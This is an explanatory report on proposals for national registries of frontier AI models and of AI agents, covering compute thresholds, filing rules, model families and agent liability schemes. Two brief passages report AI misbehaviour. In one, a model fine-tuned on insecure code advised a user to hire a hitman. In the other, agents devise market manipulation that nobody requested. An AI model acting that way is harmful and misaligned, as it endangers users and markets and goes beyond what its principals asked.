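# Proposals for a National Registry of Large AI Models

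## What is a national registry of AI models, and why would a government want one?

A national registry of AI models is a government database in which developers of the most capable models must, by law, register themselves and their models. Many countries already keep such registers for companies, cars, chemicals and medical devices. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed one for AI in the summer after ChatGPT appeared, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea in detail. In the 2024 version, a developer files ordinary commercial details and some safety information about each qualifying model before releasing it publicly, but does not have to pass a test or wait for permission.

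A national registry of AI models is meant to tell officials what companies such as OpenAI or Google are about to release. It is different from a list of the AI systems that a government itself uses. Canada published a list of that second kind in November 2025, an "AI Register" of more than 400 systems used by its federal institutions, where Canadians can look up how a ministry uses AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines that register. New York City began a similar list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under a 2019 mayoral order.

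### The basic terms

A model, in this context, is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the program instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a very large network of adjustable numbers, run it over huge quantities of text, images and other data, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. The resulting numbers, called weights, are in effect the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run it. Many companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that misuse of open-weight models can be harder to prevent and to trace.

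Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024. The United States set the threshold for a 2023 reporting rule at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much. McKernon and colleagues treat compute as a usable stand-in for how capable a model will be, at least while direct tests of capability remain unreliable.

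A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as any yet released. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, debug a program and summarise a medical paper, whereas a narrow system might only play chess. The frontier advances as more capable models are released, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Hadfield and colleagues used as their yardstick in 2023, is now years behind it. Each law or proposal sets its own threshold for what counts as a frontier model.

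### Registration, notification and licensing

Registration requires people or companies to give an agency specified information about themselves or their products, without having to pass a test first. Founders routinely register new companies by filing a name, an address and the name of an agent who will accept legal papers. The state does not judge the merits of the business. The public gets a modest but useful benefit, since anyone who wants to sue the company knows where to send the papers.

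Notification is a duty to tell an agency that something has happened. For example, a drug manufacturer that learns of a serious bad reaction in a patient must report it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a database of such reports. The report does not change the legal status of the manufacturer or the drug. President Biden's 2023 executive order created a similar duty for AI developers, who had to tell the government about models above the 10²⁶-operation threshold. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

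Licensing forbids an activity until an agency has approved it. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed the evidence and approved it. In AI, the current example is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

McKernon and colleagues also distinguish registration from mandatory standards, such as food safety rules, which govern how a business operates and which inspectors may enforce long after a product goes on sale. They would keep both standards and licences out of the registry because they consider methods for testing AI safety still too immature to write into law with confidence.

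### The argument from visibility

Proponents of a registry argue that governments know too little about large AI models. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023 that what policymakers know about these models is "entirely a function of what the relevant companies have chosen to disclose." Even the companies can only guess what their rivals are building. Without better information, officials will struggle to write sensible rules for the technology or to apply existing ones, such as export controls. Proponents also argue on democratic grounds that executives whose legal duty is to their shareholders should not be the only people deciding how fast to release a technology with very large public effects.

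Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, places the argument in a much longer history, using the scholar James Scott's idea of "legibility", that a state can govern only what it can see. Early rulers could not reliably tax land they had not mapped or people whose names they had not recorded, so they drew maps and imposed surnames. China's Qin dynasty began imposing surnames in the fourth century BCE. Registers of births, deaths, land titles, guild members and companies came later. In Hadfield's account, these records made taxation, lending and lawsuits workable at scale, but frontier AI has not yet been registered in this way.

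This is an unusual use of the word "frontier." Hadfield sets the threshold for registration at the limit of the government's knowledge, which isn't necessarily where models become dangerous. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether AI threatens human existence. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, think it could, while LeCun thinks the fear is ridiculous. A government that can't tell who is right has a reason to want better information. Someone who agrees with LeCun might still think registration isn't worth the paperwork, but that is a smaller disagreement than the one over extinction.

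States have managed many complicated technologies without a special registry, so Hadfield needs to explain why AI is harder for governments to see. One reason is that the models are general-purpose. Before 2022, most AI was part of a product or process that belonged to an identifiable business, such as a bank's system for scoring loan applications, and the bank's regulator could ask about it. A general-purpose model can underlie thousands of products at once. Hadfield compares it to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through rules for appliances. Bengio and colleagues give the comparison some support, warning that when one model underlies applications in health care, finance and other sectors, a single fault can spread to all of them.

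Another difficulty is that nobody understands how the models work. When an aircraft's autopilot fails, engineers can trace the failure to instructions that a person wrote, but they cannot do this with a trained network. In one experiment that Hadfield cites, researchers further trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and it went on to advise a user with marital troubles to hire a hitman. This lack of understanding seems a weaker reason for a registry than it first appears, because a developer cannot disclose what it does not know. But a developer can disclose its tests and their results, and an official reading filings from several developers might notice that one had found a dangerous ability the others had never tested for.

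Registration would help most with secrecy, because developers already have the information that regulators lack. Regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, and inventors who want a patent must publish how their invention works. Frontier AI developers instead rely on trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and outsiders cannot simply rebuild their models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. This is a problem for the 2024 design, because if the duty to register begins only at public release, a company could use its strongest model internally for months without telling anyone.

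Voluntary disclosure has also been shrinking. Wan and colleagues score developers out of 100 on how much they make public, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute, which a registry would cover, were among the most opaque topics. The averages are not strictly comparable, because the team rewrote its criteria and added companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. But most of the developers in both editions also scored lower, with Meta dropping 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its compute figure. Their index covers only public disclosure, so governments may know more than it suggests, but it is a fair guide to what officials can find out without asking the companies.

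By December 2026 the claim that officials depend wholly on companies' goodwill needs some correction. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Less has changed in Washington:

- Under an executive order of June 2026, national security agencies are to test models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. They then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' early access to the models that cross the line. Taking part is voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order has no public definition of which models count.
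- The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month.
- In September six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment on audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the country would stick with self-regulation.

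The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But neither that bill nor its two main rivals in Congress has become law, and federal officials still have no standing legal right to a full account of who is building which AI models.

### What registries do in other industries

Every modern car has a unique vehicle identification number, and its owner must register it with a motor vehicle department. This sort of registration is mostly for tracing things. The police can use the number to connect a car with its owner, and a manufacturer can use it to work out which cars have a faulty part.

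Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens get closer attention. They must register with the US Federal Select Agent Program and state which pathogens or toxins they will handle, who has access, and what safety and security measures are in place. McKernon and colleagues add that officials check these statements through inspections and run background checks on key people.

Hadfield lists pesticide registration among the precedents for AI, but it is much more like licensing. Manufacturers must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency, which first reviews evidence about the product's safety and can refuse. Whether other industries show that registration is a light burden therefore depends on the industry. The AI proposals mostly resemble the registration of companies and cars, though people disagree about whether they would stay that way.

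Size thresholds also have precedents. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires a supplier to register a substance only if its volume exceeds one tonne a year. A compute threshold would similarly spare small AI developers.

### The four purposes

McKernon and colleagues give four purposes for a model registry: monitoring the technology, enforcing rules, providing a basis for new rules, and building expertise in government.

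The visibility argument applies most directly to monitoring, because officials would have a single record of which frontier models were on the market, what they could do and what risks their developers had found. Figures for compute and training data would also help with forecasting, since researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the resources used to train a model and its performance. In an emergency, governments could use their registries to share information across borders, as they do with records of nuclear material.

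A registry could help with enforcement, because an agency can do little with a rule about models above a certain size if it cannot find those models. Officials could use the registry to identify the models a rule covers, contact the people responsible and check compliance. Today they would often have to take a company's word. Some of the relevant laws are old, including export controls and the ban on developing biological weapons. The registry would not add any safety standards, so its value for enforcement depends on what other laws require.

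Officials could also use the entries to design new rules, sorting models by capability, openness or compute and regulating only the group that caused a problem. If a separate system collected reports of accidents, they could match each accident to the model involved. McKernon and colleagues say they do not intend the registry as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Developers might understandably be suspicious, because McKernon and colleagues also list what could be built on it: outside audits, compulsory safety evaluations, limits on who may use the strongest models, mandatory off-switches and licensing.

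The last purpose is to build expertise within government. Civil servants who read technical filings from every frontier developer would learn to interpret them, and could then advise colleagues in other departments. Hadfield hopes the registry would be the "seed crystal" for any later regulator. The US government already has one centre with such expertise, the Commerce Department's successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It is usually called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the registry themselves, with as little outsourcing as possible, which fits this purpose because a contractor who read the filings would keep most of the knowledge.

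## Who has proposed a registry, and how do the designs differ?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has contributed to nearly every scholarly proposal for a registry of frontier models. She was at the University of Toronto when the first one appeared, in July 2023, and had moved to Johns Hopkins University by January 2025. In 2023 she was also an independent policy adviser to OpenAI, a role she had held since 2018. The connection is relevant because large companies can handle paperwork that would strain a smaller rival. But it probably didn't make the proposal more favorable to OpenAI, because the threshold was slightly above GPT-4, which made OpenAI's next model an obvious candidate for registration.

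### The 2023 proposal

Hadfield and colleagues made their case in a short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was then its president and had earlier been a justice of the California Supreme Court. The other, Tim O'Reilly, founded the technology publisher O'Reilly Media. They asked governments to take three steps:

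1. Set up a national register of large generative models above a threshold of size and capability.
2. Require developers by law to register, and to describe their models to the government in confidence. The models and the training data would stay with the company.
3. Make it unlawful to deploy or use a model that should be on the register and isn't.

The ban would push developers to register, since a developer that didn't would have no lawful customers. This makes the proposal stricter than the word "registration" suggests, since someone who forgets to register a car, for example, only pays a fine.

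Hadfield and colleagues wrote their commentary partly in response to the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have required developers of models like those behind ChatGPT to enter details in a public database. They wanted only the government to see trade secrets. They also wanted registration to impose no other substantive duties "at this point", which leaves room for adding some later. If lawmakers later saw a need to license some models, such as those that help manage the power grid, licensing would build on the register.

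The commentary suggests that existing federal laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the United States start a registry without new legislation. That seems plausible for collecting some of the information. It is harder to see which existing law would let an agency ban the use of unregistered models across the economy, and the commentary does not name one.

### The 2024 design

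Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, published the fuller version in September 2024. Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield wrote it in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. The report is about 60 pages long and covers questions the commentary left open, such as what a filing should contain and who should run the registry.

McKernon and colleagues set three principles for the register. It should collect only what its purposes require, impose no mandatory standards or licences, and be compatible with registers in other countries. Their reasons were partly political, since AI companies had already paid for heavy lobbying against regulation and would have less to oppose in a lighter scheme. The design is minimal only in relative terms, because the recommended filing has eleven headings, from the developer's contact details to its security measures.

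The principle of compatibility is mostly new. Without it, a developer that sells in many countries could have to report roughly the same facts on many different forms. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries align their questions or recognise each other's registrations, and that they might eventually share a single international register. They concede that few international standards exist yet for the harder topics, such as testing models and protecting them from theft, and want governments to pay for developing some.

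They still want each register to be national, because a city or state would struggle to enforce the rules against the largest technology companies, and an international body would first need many governments to agree. Their design also goes beyond the 2023 commentary in two ways. Developers could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones, and they would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Without grouping, a company that releases a new version every few weeks would spend a lot of time on forms, and the register would fill with near-duplicates.

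### Hadfield's 2026 version

Hadfield proposed a registry again in 2026, this time as sole author, in a Perspective (an essay that argues for a position) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its proposal for models closely follows the 2023 commentary and would require commercial customers to check that a model has a valid registration. She adds that filing would force a company to keep a good internal account of what it is building, which is useful even if no official ever reads the filing.

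The larger change is that Hadfield now presents the registry alongside a register of AI agents and a system of "regulatory markets", which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a regulatory market, the government sets a required outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The government then licenses competing private regulators to work out the tests and technical requirements, and every AI developer must satisfy one of these regulators.

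A government could adopt the registry without the other two proposals. If it adopted all three, developers would face binding safety requirements, though none would come from the registry itself. This difference matters to anyone who supports registration because it is light regulation. In *AI safety and governance*, Hadfield also mentions working on this kind of legal infrastructure globally, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

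### Registration as one part of a larger scheme

Other proposals from the same period never meant registration to stand alone. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out three "building blocks" in the same month as the Carnegie commentary:

- a process for writing safety standards for frontier models
- registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators can see what developers are doing
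- ways to make developers comply with the standards

The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. One was Hadfield, whose listed affiliations included OpenAI. Not every author endorses every claim, according to a note.

Hadfield wants models registered because the government doesn't understand them. Anderljung and colleagues focus instead on models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and they want regulators to have the information needed to write and enforce the right standards. They give little detail about the register itself. In discussing visibility, they cover voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection, but they don't say what an entry would contain or what would happen to an unregistered model.

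"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) is much more specific about compliance. It starts with voluntary certification, then moves to an authority that can fine companies or bar them from the market. It reserves licensing for the riskiest activities, where other methods look inadequate, and says licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. A licence might be required to release a model, as with a new drug. It might also be required to develop one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without ever selling it.

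The boundary between registration and licensing is blurred. They cite the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, as an example of government approval during development. McKernon and colleagues cite the same program as a precedent for registration. Both descriptions are fair, since the laboratories file information and also submit to inspections.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked for considerably more. Hadfield was again among the 25 authors, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. One of their least demanding proposals was that regulators require developers to register key information about frontier systems and their data sets "throughout their life cycle". They also wanted outside auditors to have deep access from the start of development, developers to have to show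 that their plans keep risks acceptable, and governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems or halt them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety information instead of registering their models. Its ten authors, including Hadfield, worked at the University of Toronto, Oxford, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, among other places. Developers would tell the government about current and upcoming training runs, test results, accidents and near misses. They would share the safety information, but not the commercial details, with independent experts and with only those developers that also contributed.

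Reporting could be voluntary at first. Companies might pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they cooperated. If a government made reporting compulsory, it could punish false reports and protect companies from lawsuits over honest ones. That protection matters because a company that must hand over its test results has a reason to test less thoroughly. A registry that asks for test results creates the same incentive. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field, whereas McKernon and colleagues want one central database.

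These proposals come from a connected group of researchers. Hadfield worked on all of them, and Anderljung and Kolt each worked on two. By 2024 the group had settled on the view that governments need more information from AI developers. Their agreement is less impressive than the number of names suggests, because it doesn't come from several independent groups.

### Registering training runs

A government could also ask developers to report a model before training it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists this safety measure as "pre-registration", in which a developer tells a state body about an upcoming training run above a certain size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies start by notifying the government of planned frontier runs. As the risks grew, regulators could require a risk assessment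 before each run, and eventually perhaps regulatory approval, which rocket launches already need.

Early notice would cover a model that a company trains for its own use and never releases, which the 2024 registry would miss. However, nobody can test the model at that stage. The developer can report its plans, computing power and guesses about what the model will be able to do, but officials would need a later filing to learn whether the guesses were right.

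### Registering AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools, perhaps by sending emails, signing contracts or spending money. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) worried that such systems would enter the economy without any legal identity. In her 2026 article, she borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who proposed asking an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to choose a product, sign supply contracts and possibly hire people. If it then failed to pay a supplier, the supplier might not know whom to sue.

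A supplier that deals with an AI agent may have no way to find the person who gave the agent its instructions, who is the obvious one to hold responsible. Companies already have a registered address for legal papers, and Hadfield wants something similar for agents. In the simpler version, each agent's entry would name a human or a company that answers for it. In the more radical version, agents would become legal persons that could own property, sue and be sued, and they would need assets or insurance to pay what they owed.

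Model registers and agent registers have little in common. A model register is for officials who need to know about a powerful technology, so most of it can stay secret. An agent register is for customers, suppliers and courts, who would need to be able to look things up in it. It would also have far more entries, because only a handful of companies build frontier models but millions of agents may run on them. Suppliers could not use a model register to find out whose agent had placed a particular order, nor could officials use an agent register to find out whether the underlying model could help design a weapon.

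In early 2026, Hadfield still treated it as uncertain whether highly independent agents would be feasible. That caution is now largely outdated. By June, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) described AI systems that plan live events, trade financial instruments and sometimes devise market manipulation that no human requested.

Two 2025 papers laid the groundwork for agent registration. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues, including senior authors Hadfield and Anderljung, argued that training agents to behave well is not enough and that agents also need shared systems around them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh pointed out that even private institutions such as credit rating agencies depend on legally defined identities, which agents lack.

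Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has the most developed design for a register of agents. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records more about the agent and gives legal protections in return, chiefly limited liability. A claimant could not ordinarily pursue the owner's other assets, though courts could withdraw this protection in cases of abuse, as they can with companies. Full registration also requires a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read. The register would run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

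Limited liability is meant to encourage owners to register without a government mandate, and the records would help insurers price the risks. This looks attractive for an ordinary business, although a legislature or court would presumably still have to recognise the protection. It offers much less to a fraudster, who doesn't plan to be found. To deal with fraud, the scheme would need banks and online shops to turn unregistered agents away. A proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers lets them decide whether to do so. Agents would file profiles with private registries, and the other party to a deal could check as much or as little as the risk seemed to justify. Hadfield doubts that private registries will be enough, because they bind only their own members and the people who deal with them, and an agent may harm someone who is neither.

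Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, criticise Werbach's design for acting only after something has gone wrong. They would register AI systems and data as legal objects, each tied to a responsible person and to machine-readable rules. Software would check every significant action against those rules before the agent took it. This would prevent more harm if it worked, but it requires far more of the technology than a register does. They say the design still needs, among other things, a full threat model and tests in practice.

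All these designs have to settle what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* explains that this is hard because agents have no bodies, can copy themselves, split and merge, and often consist of several running copies of different models. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent that makes a thousand copies of itself needs one registry entry or a thousand. The blog proposes the "A-corp", a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, which would give courts something more stable than the software to hold responsible.

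Lawmakers have started to take an interest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, announced a legal entity for agents in Delaware, where many large American companies register. They sponsor the proposal, so their account is not neutral. In Congress, a draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission register companies whose agents manage people's accounts on large online platforms. Those companies would have to certify that they meet duties on privacy, data use and cybersecurity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would therefore register providers rather than individual agents, and it would attach the kind of standards that McKernon and colleagues kept out of their model registry.

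### The designs compared

| Proposal | Purpose | What goes on the register | Legal force | Relation to licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Government knowledge of frontier models | Models above a threshold | Compulsory, with a ban on unregistered models | Stands alone, but could support licences later |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Public safety | Information on frontier models and their development | Compulsory, alongside safety standards | Part of a scheme that may lead to licences |
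| Bengio and colleagues, *Managing extreme AI risks*, 2023 | Preventing extreme harm | Frontier systems and their data sets | Compulsory | Part of a scheme that includes licences for exceptionally capable systems |
| Kolt and colleagues, 2024 | Sharing safety information | No register, only reports on models, training runs and incidents | Voluntary or compulsory | Proposes no licence |
| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Monitoring, enforcement, new rules and expertise | Models above a threshold, before release | Compulsory, with checks by business users and fines | Stands alone, and any licence would be separate |
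| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025 | Early warning of risks | Planned training runs | Compulsory notification | First stage on a path that may end in approval |
| Hadfield, models, 2026 | Government knowledge of frontier models | Frontier models | Compulsory, with checks by commercial buyers | Stands alone, beside a separate market of licensed regulators |
| Hadfield, agents, 2026 | Accountability in court | Agents and whoever answers for them | Compulsory | Comes before any rules on training and conduct |
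| Werbach, 2026 | Accountability and insurance | Agents, in three tiers | Voluntary, with limited liability as the reward | Stands alone |
| Blycha and colleagues, 2026 | Legal responsibility and control of agents' actions | AI systems and data, tied to a responsible person | Governments could make it a condition of regulated activity | Works with rules that software checks before each action |

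## Which models would have to be registered?

Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to register large generative models from a point "near and slightly above" the capabilities of GPT-4. They would have defined that point by both capability and size, measured as either training compute or the number of parameters (weights), but they gave no figure. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, so the threshold would have been a little higher. But this is an outsider's estimate, based on the hardware and the training time. A law would have needed a specific number, because a rival company in 2023 could only have guessed whether its own model was slightly bigger than GPT-4.

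McKernon and colleagues supplied numbers the following year. Under their design, a developer would have to register a model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- It uses at least 10¹² active parameters when it runs.
- Its training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data on a listed dangerous field or has demonstrably made such a field easier for newcomers to enter.

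The dangerous fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyber-attacks, and the ability of an AI system to copy or improve itself. McKernon and colleagues took the 10²³ figure from President Biden's executive order, which applied it only to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The word "active" matters because some models use only part of their network to process each token. QMoE, for example, has 1.6 × 10¹² parameters, but only a small minority are likely to be in use at any moment. A test based on total parameters would have covered it, even though smaller models that use their whole network can outperform such models.

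McKernon and colleagues offer these figures as an example, meant to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation. At the time, the largest known training run had used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest known training dataset, for Meta's Llama 3.1, had 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens.

Hadfield justifies her threshold by the limit of what the government knows, whereas McKernon and colleagues justify theirs by the aim of registering every model that might cause significant harm.

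In 2024, the aims of tracking danger and marking the limit of officials' knowledge both led to a threshold just above the best existing models. Over time, a threshold meant to track danger should fall as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, while one meant to mark the limit of officials' knowledge should rise, because officials will already have read the filings on earlier generations.

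### A worked example

Researchers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The rule multiplies by six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. For Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, the rule gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

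Suppose a developer trains a model with 10¹² active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer must register it. The model also meets the test for active parameters.

Suppose another developer trains a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times GPT-4's estimated compute, so the model would probably have qualified under the 2023 proposal, but it falls short of all three size tests. If the developer then trains it further, perhaps on mathematics and programming problems, and this adds 40 percent to the compute, the total comes to 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would then have to register, because McKernon and colleagues include retraining, fine-tuning and other later training in the total.

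This model is over the threshold by less than 1 percent, but the same design allows developers an error of up to 10 percent in the compute they report, so two honest engineers could disagree about whether it needs to be registered. The Institute for Law & AI fairly answers such complaints by pointing out that governments set numerical limits even though few things change in nature at a particular number. A developer close to the threshold would still have a reason to stop training early or to choose a low estimate of its compute.

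Including later training is also open to dispute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only the main training run, so the model in the example would never have to be registered. They point out that scaling laws are based on that run, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent more compute. Recalculating the figure whenever a developer or one of its customers fine-tuned a model would also be very burdensome.

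The 1 percent figure is out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry observers who put later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many expected the share to grow. In the example it is 29 percent. The complaint about burden still has merit, although the 2024 design's rules on model families address it.

For most large models, the compute test alone determines whether they must be registered, so the tests for tokens and parameters add less than they seem to. A model trained on 10¹⁴ tokens will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP anyway unless it has fewer than about 170 billion active parameters. Similarly, the parameter test matters only for models trained on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens.

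### When the duty begins

McKernon and colleagues tie the registration deadline to a model's public release, which they define as giving members of the public access to the model, either directly or through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use it). They rejected earlier deadlines for now because a developer that filed before training would know less about the model and would also have to file for many experimental models that it never releases. Release also greatly increases the number of people who might misuse the model.

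McKernon and colleagues write that other industries register earlier, with drug companies registering before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacturing begins, and nuclear operators from the design stage. They accept that an AI model could also do harm before release, if its developer lost control of it during testing or if someone stole the weights. In the long term they want governments to have insight into models while they are being developed, but this would take far more staff and far more cooperation from companies.

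The 2024 design would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and this gap matters more in 2026 than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Some of that work may involve models already on sale. But a developer could also use an unreleased model to write much of the company's code, or to help build the next model, without filing anything. The design also leaves unclear whether giving a few selected companies access would count as public release.

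Some other proposals call for early notice, which would help here even if it were only a few lines long. Heim and Koessler point out that companies plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute beforehand, so they could report at least that estimate. The full filing could still wait until the model was ready for release.

### What counts as a new model

Developers constantly adjust their models, and it isn't obvious when an adjusted model becomes a new one. OpenAI published GPT-3 as a group of eight models, and by 2024 at least fifty could be described by that name. Under McKernon and colleagues' rules for model families, a new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous best by 20 percent in size, compute or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of a dangerous ability. For example, a new version of the model registered at 1.01 × 10²⁶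 FLOP would need a full entry if its compute reached about 1.2 × 10²⁶. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.

Two rules would discourage a company from putting all its models into one family. Every member would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one, and a model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family.

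The 20 percent rule has a loophole. A developer could make six releases in a row, each using 15 percent more compute than the last, and more than double the total without ever having to file a full entry. The twice-yearly updates should show the change, but possibly months after the release.

### How many models would qualify?

Outsiders can only estimate how many models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, though officials with a registry would not have to. Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10²⁵, the European Union's threshold. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That method puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the true figure could easily be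 above or below 10²⁶.

The number has probably risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch counts separate large training runs but not the variants that developers build on them, so its projections are a reasonable guide to the number of model families on a register.

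A small office could manage 30 model families, but a few hundred would be much harder, and most of those would be well behind the frontier. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would be 13 times the threshold.

Smaller companies would also start having to register models as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10²⁶-FLOP training run would cost about $70 million. They cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which would put the cost near $35 million today.

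A government could avoid this by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Epoch's median projection is that only about 11 notable models in 2030 will exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute. A moving threshold would suit Hadfield's purpose well, since she expected the threshold to change and cares most about models beyond what officials already understand. It would suit McKernon and colleagues less well, because a model doesn't become safer when someone trains a bigger one.

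The dangerous-field test could cover many more models than the size tests. By May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP. Any of them that made cyber-attacks easier for a beginner would qualify, and a model that is good at programming may well do so. The test also requires that someone has demonstrated the ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that legal triggers based on dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for those properties, and a developer that never tested its model for hacking might never have to register it.

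### Is compute still a good measure?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this and her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's premise. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Each of these links is loose, so compute is a very crude measure of risk. But they think Hooker gives too little weight to the purpose of a threshold. They would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would leave decisions about safety measures to proper tests. Compute suits that role because it is inexpensive to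 calculate, developers can estimate it in advance, and the companies that rent out the chips can confirm it without seeing trade secrets.

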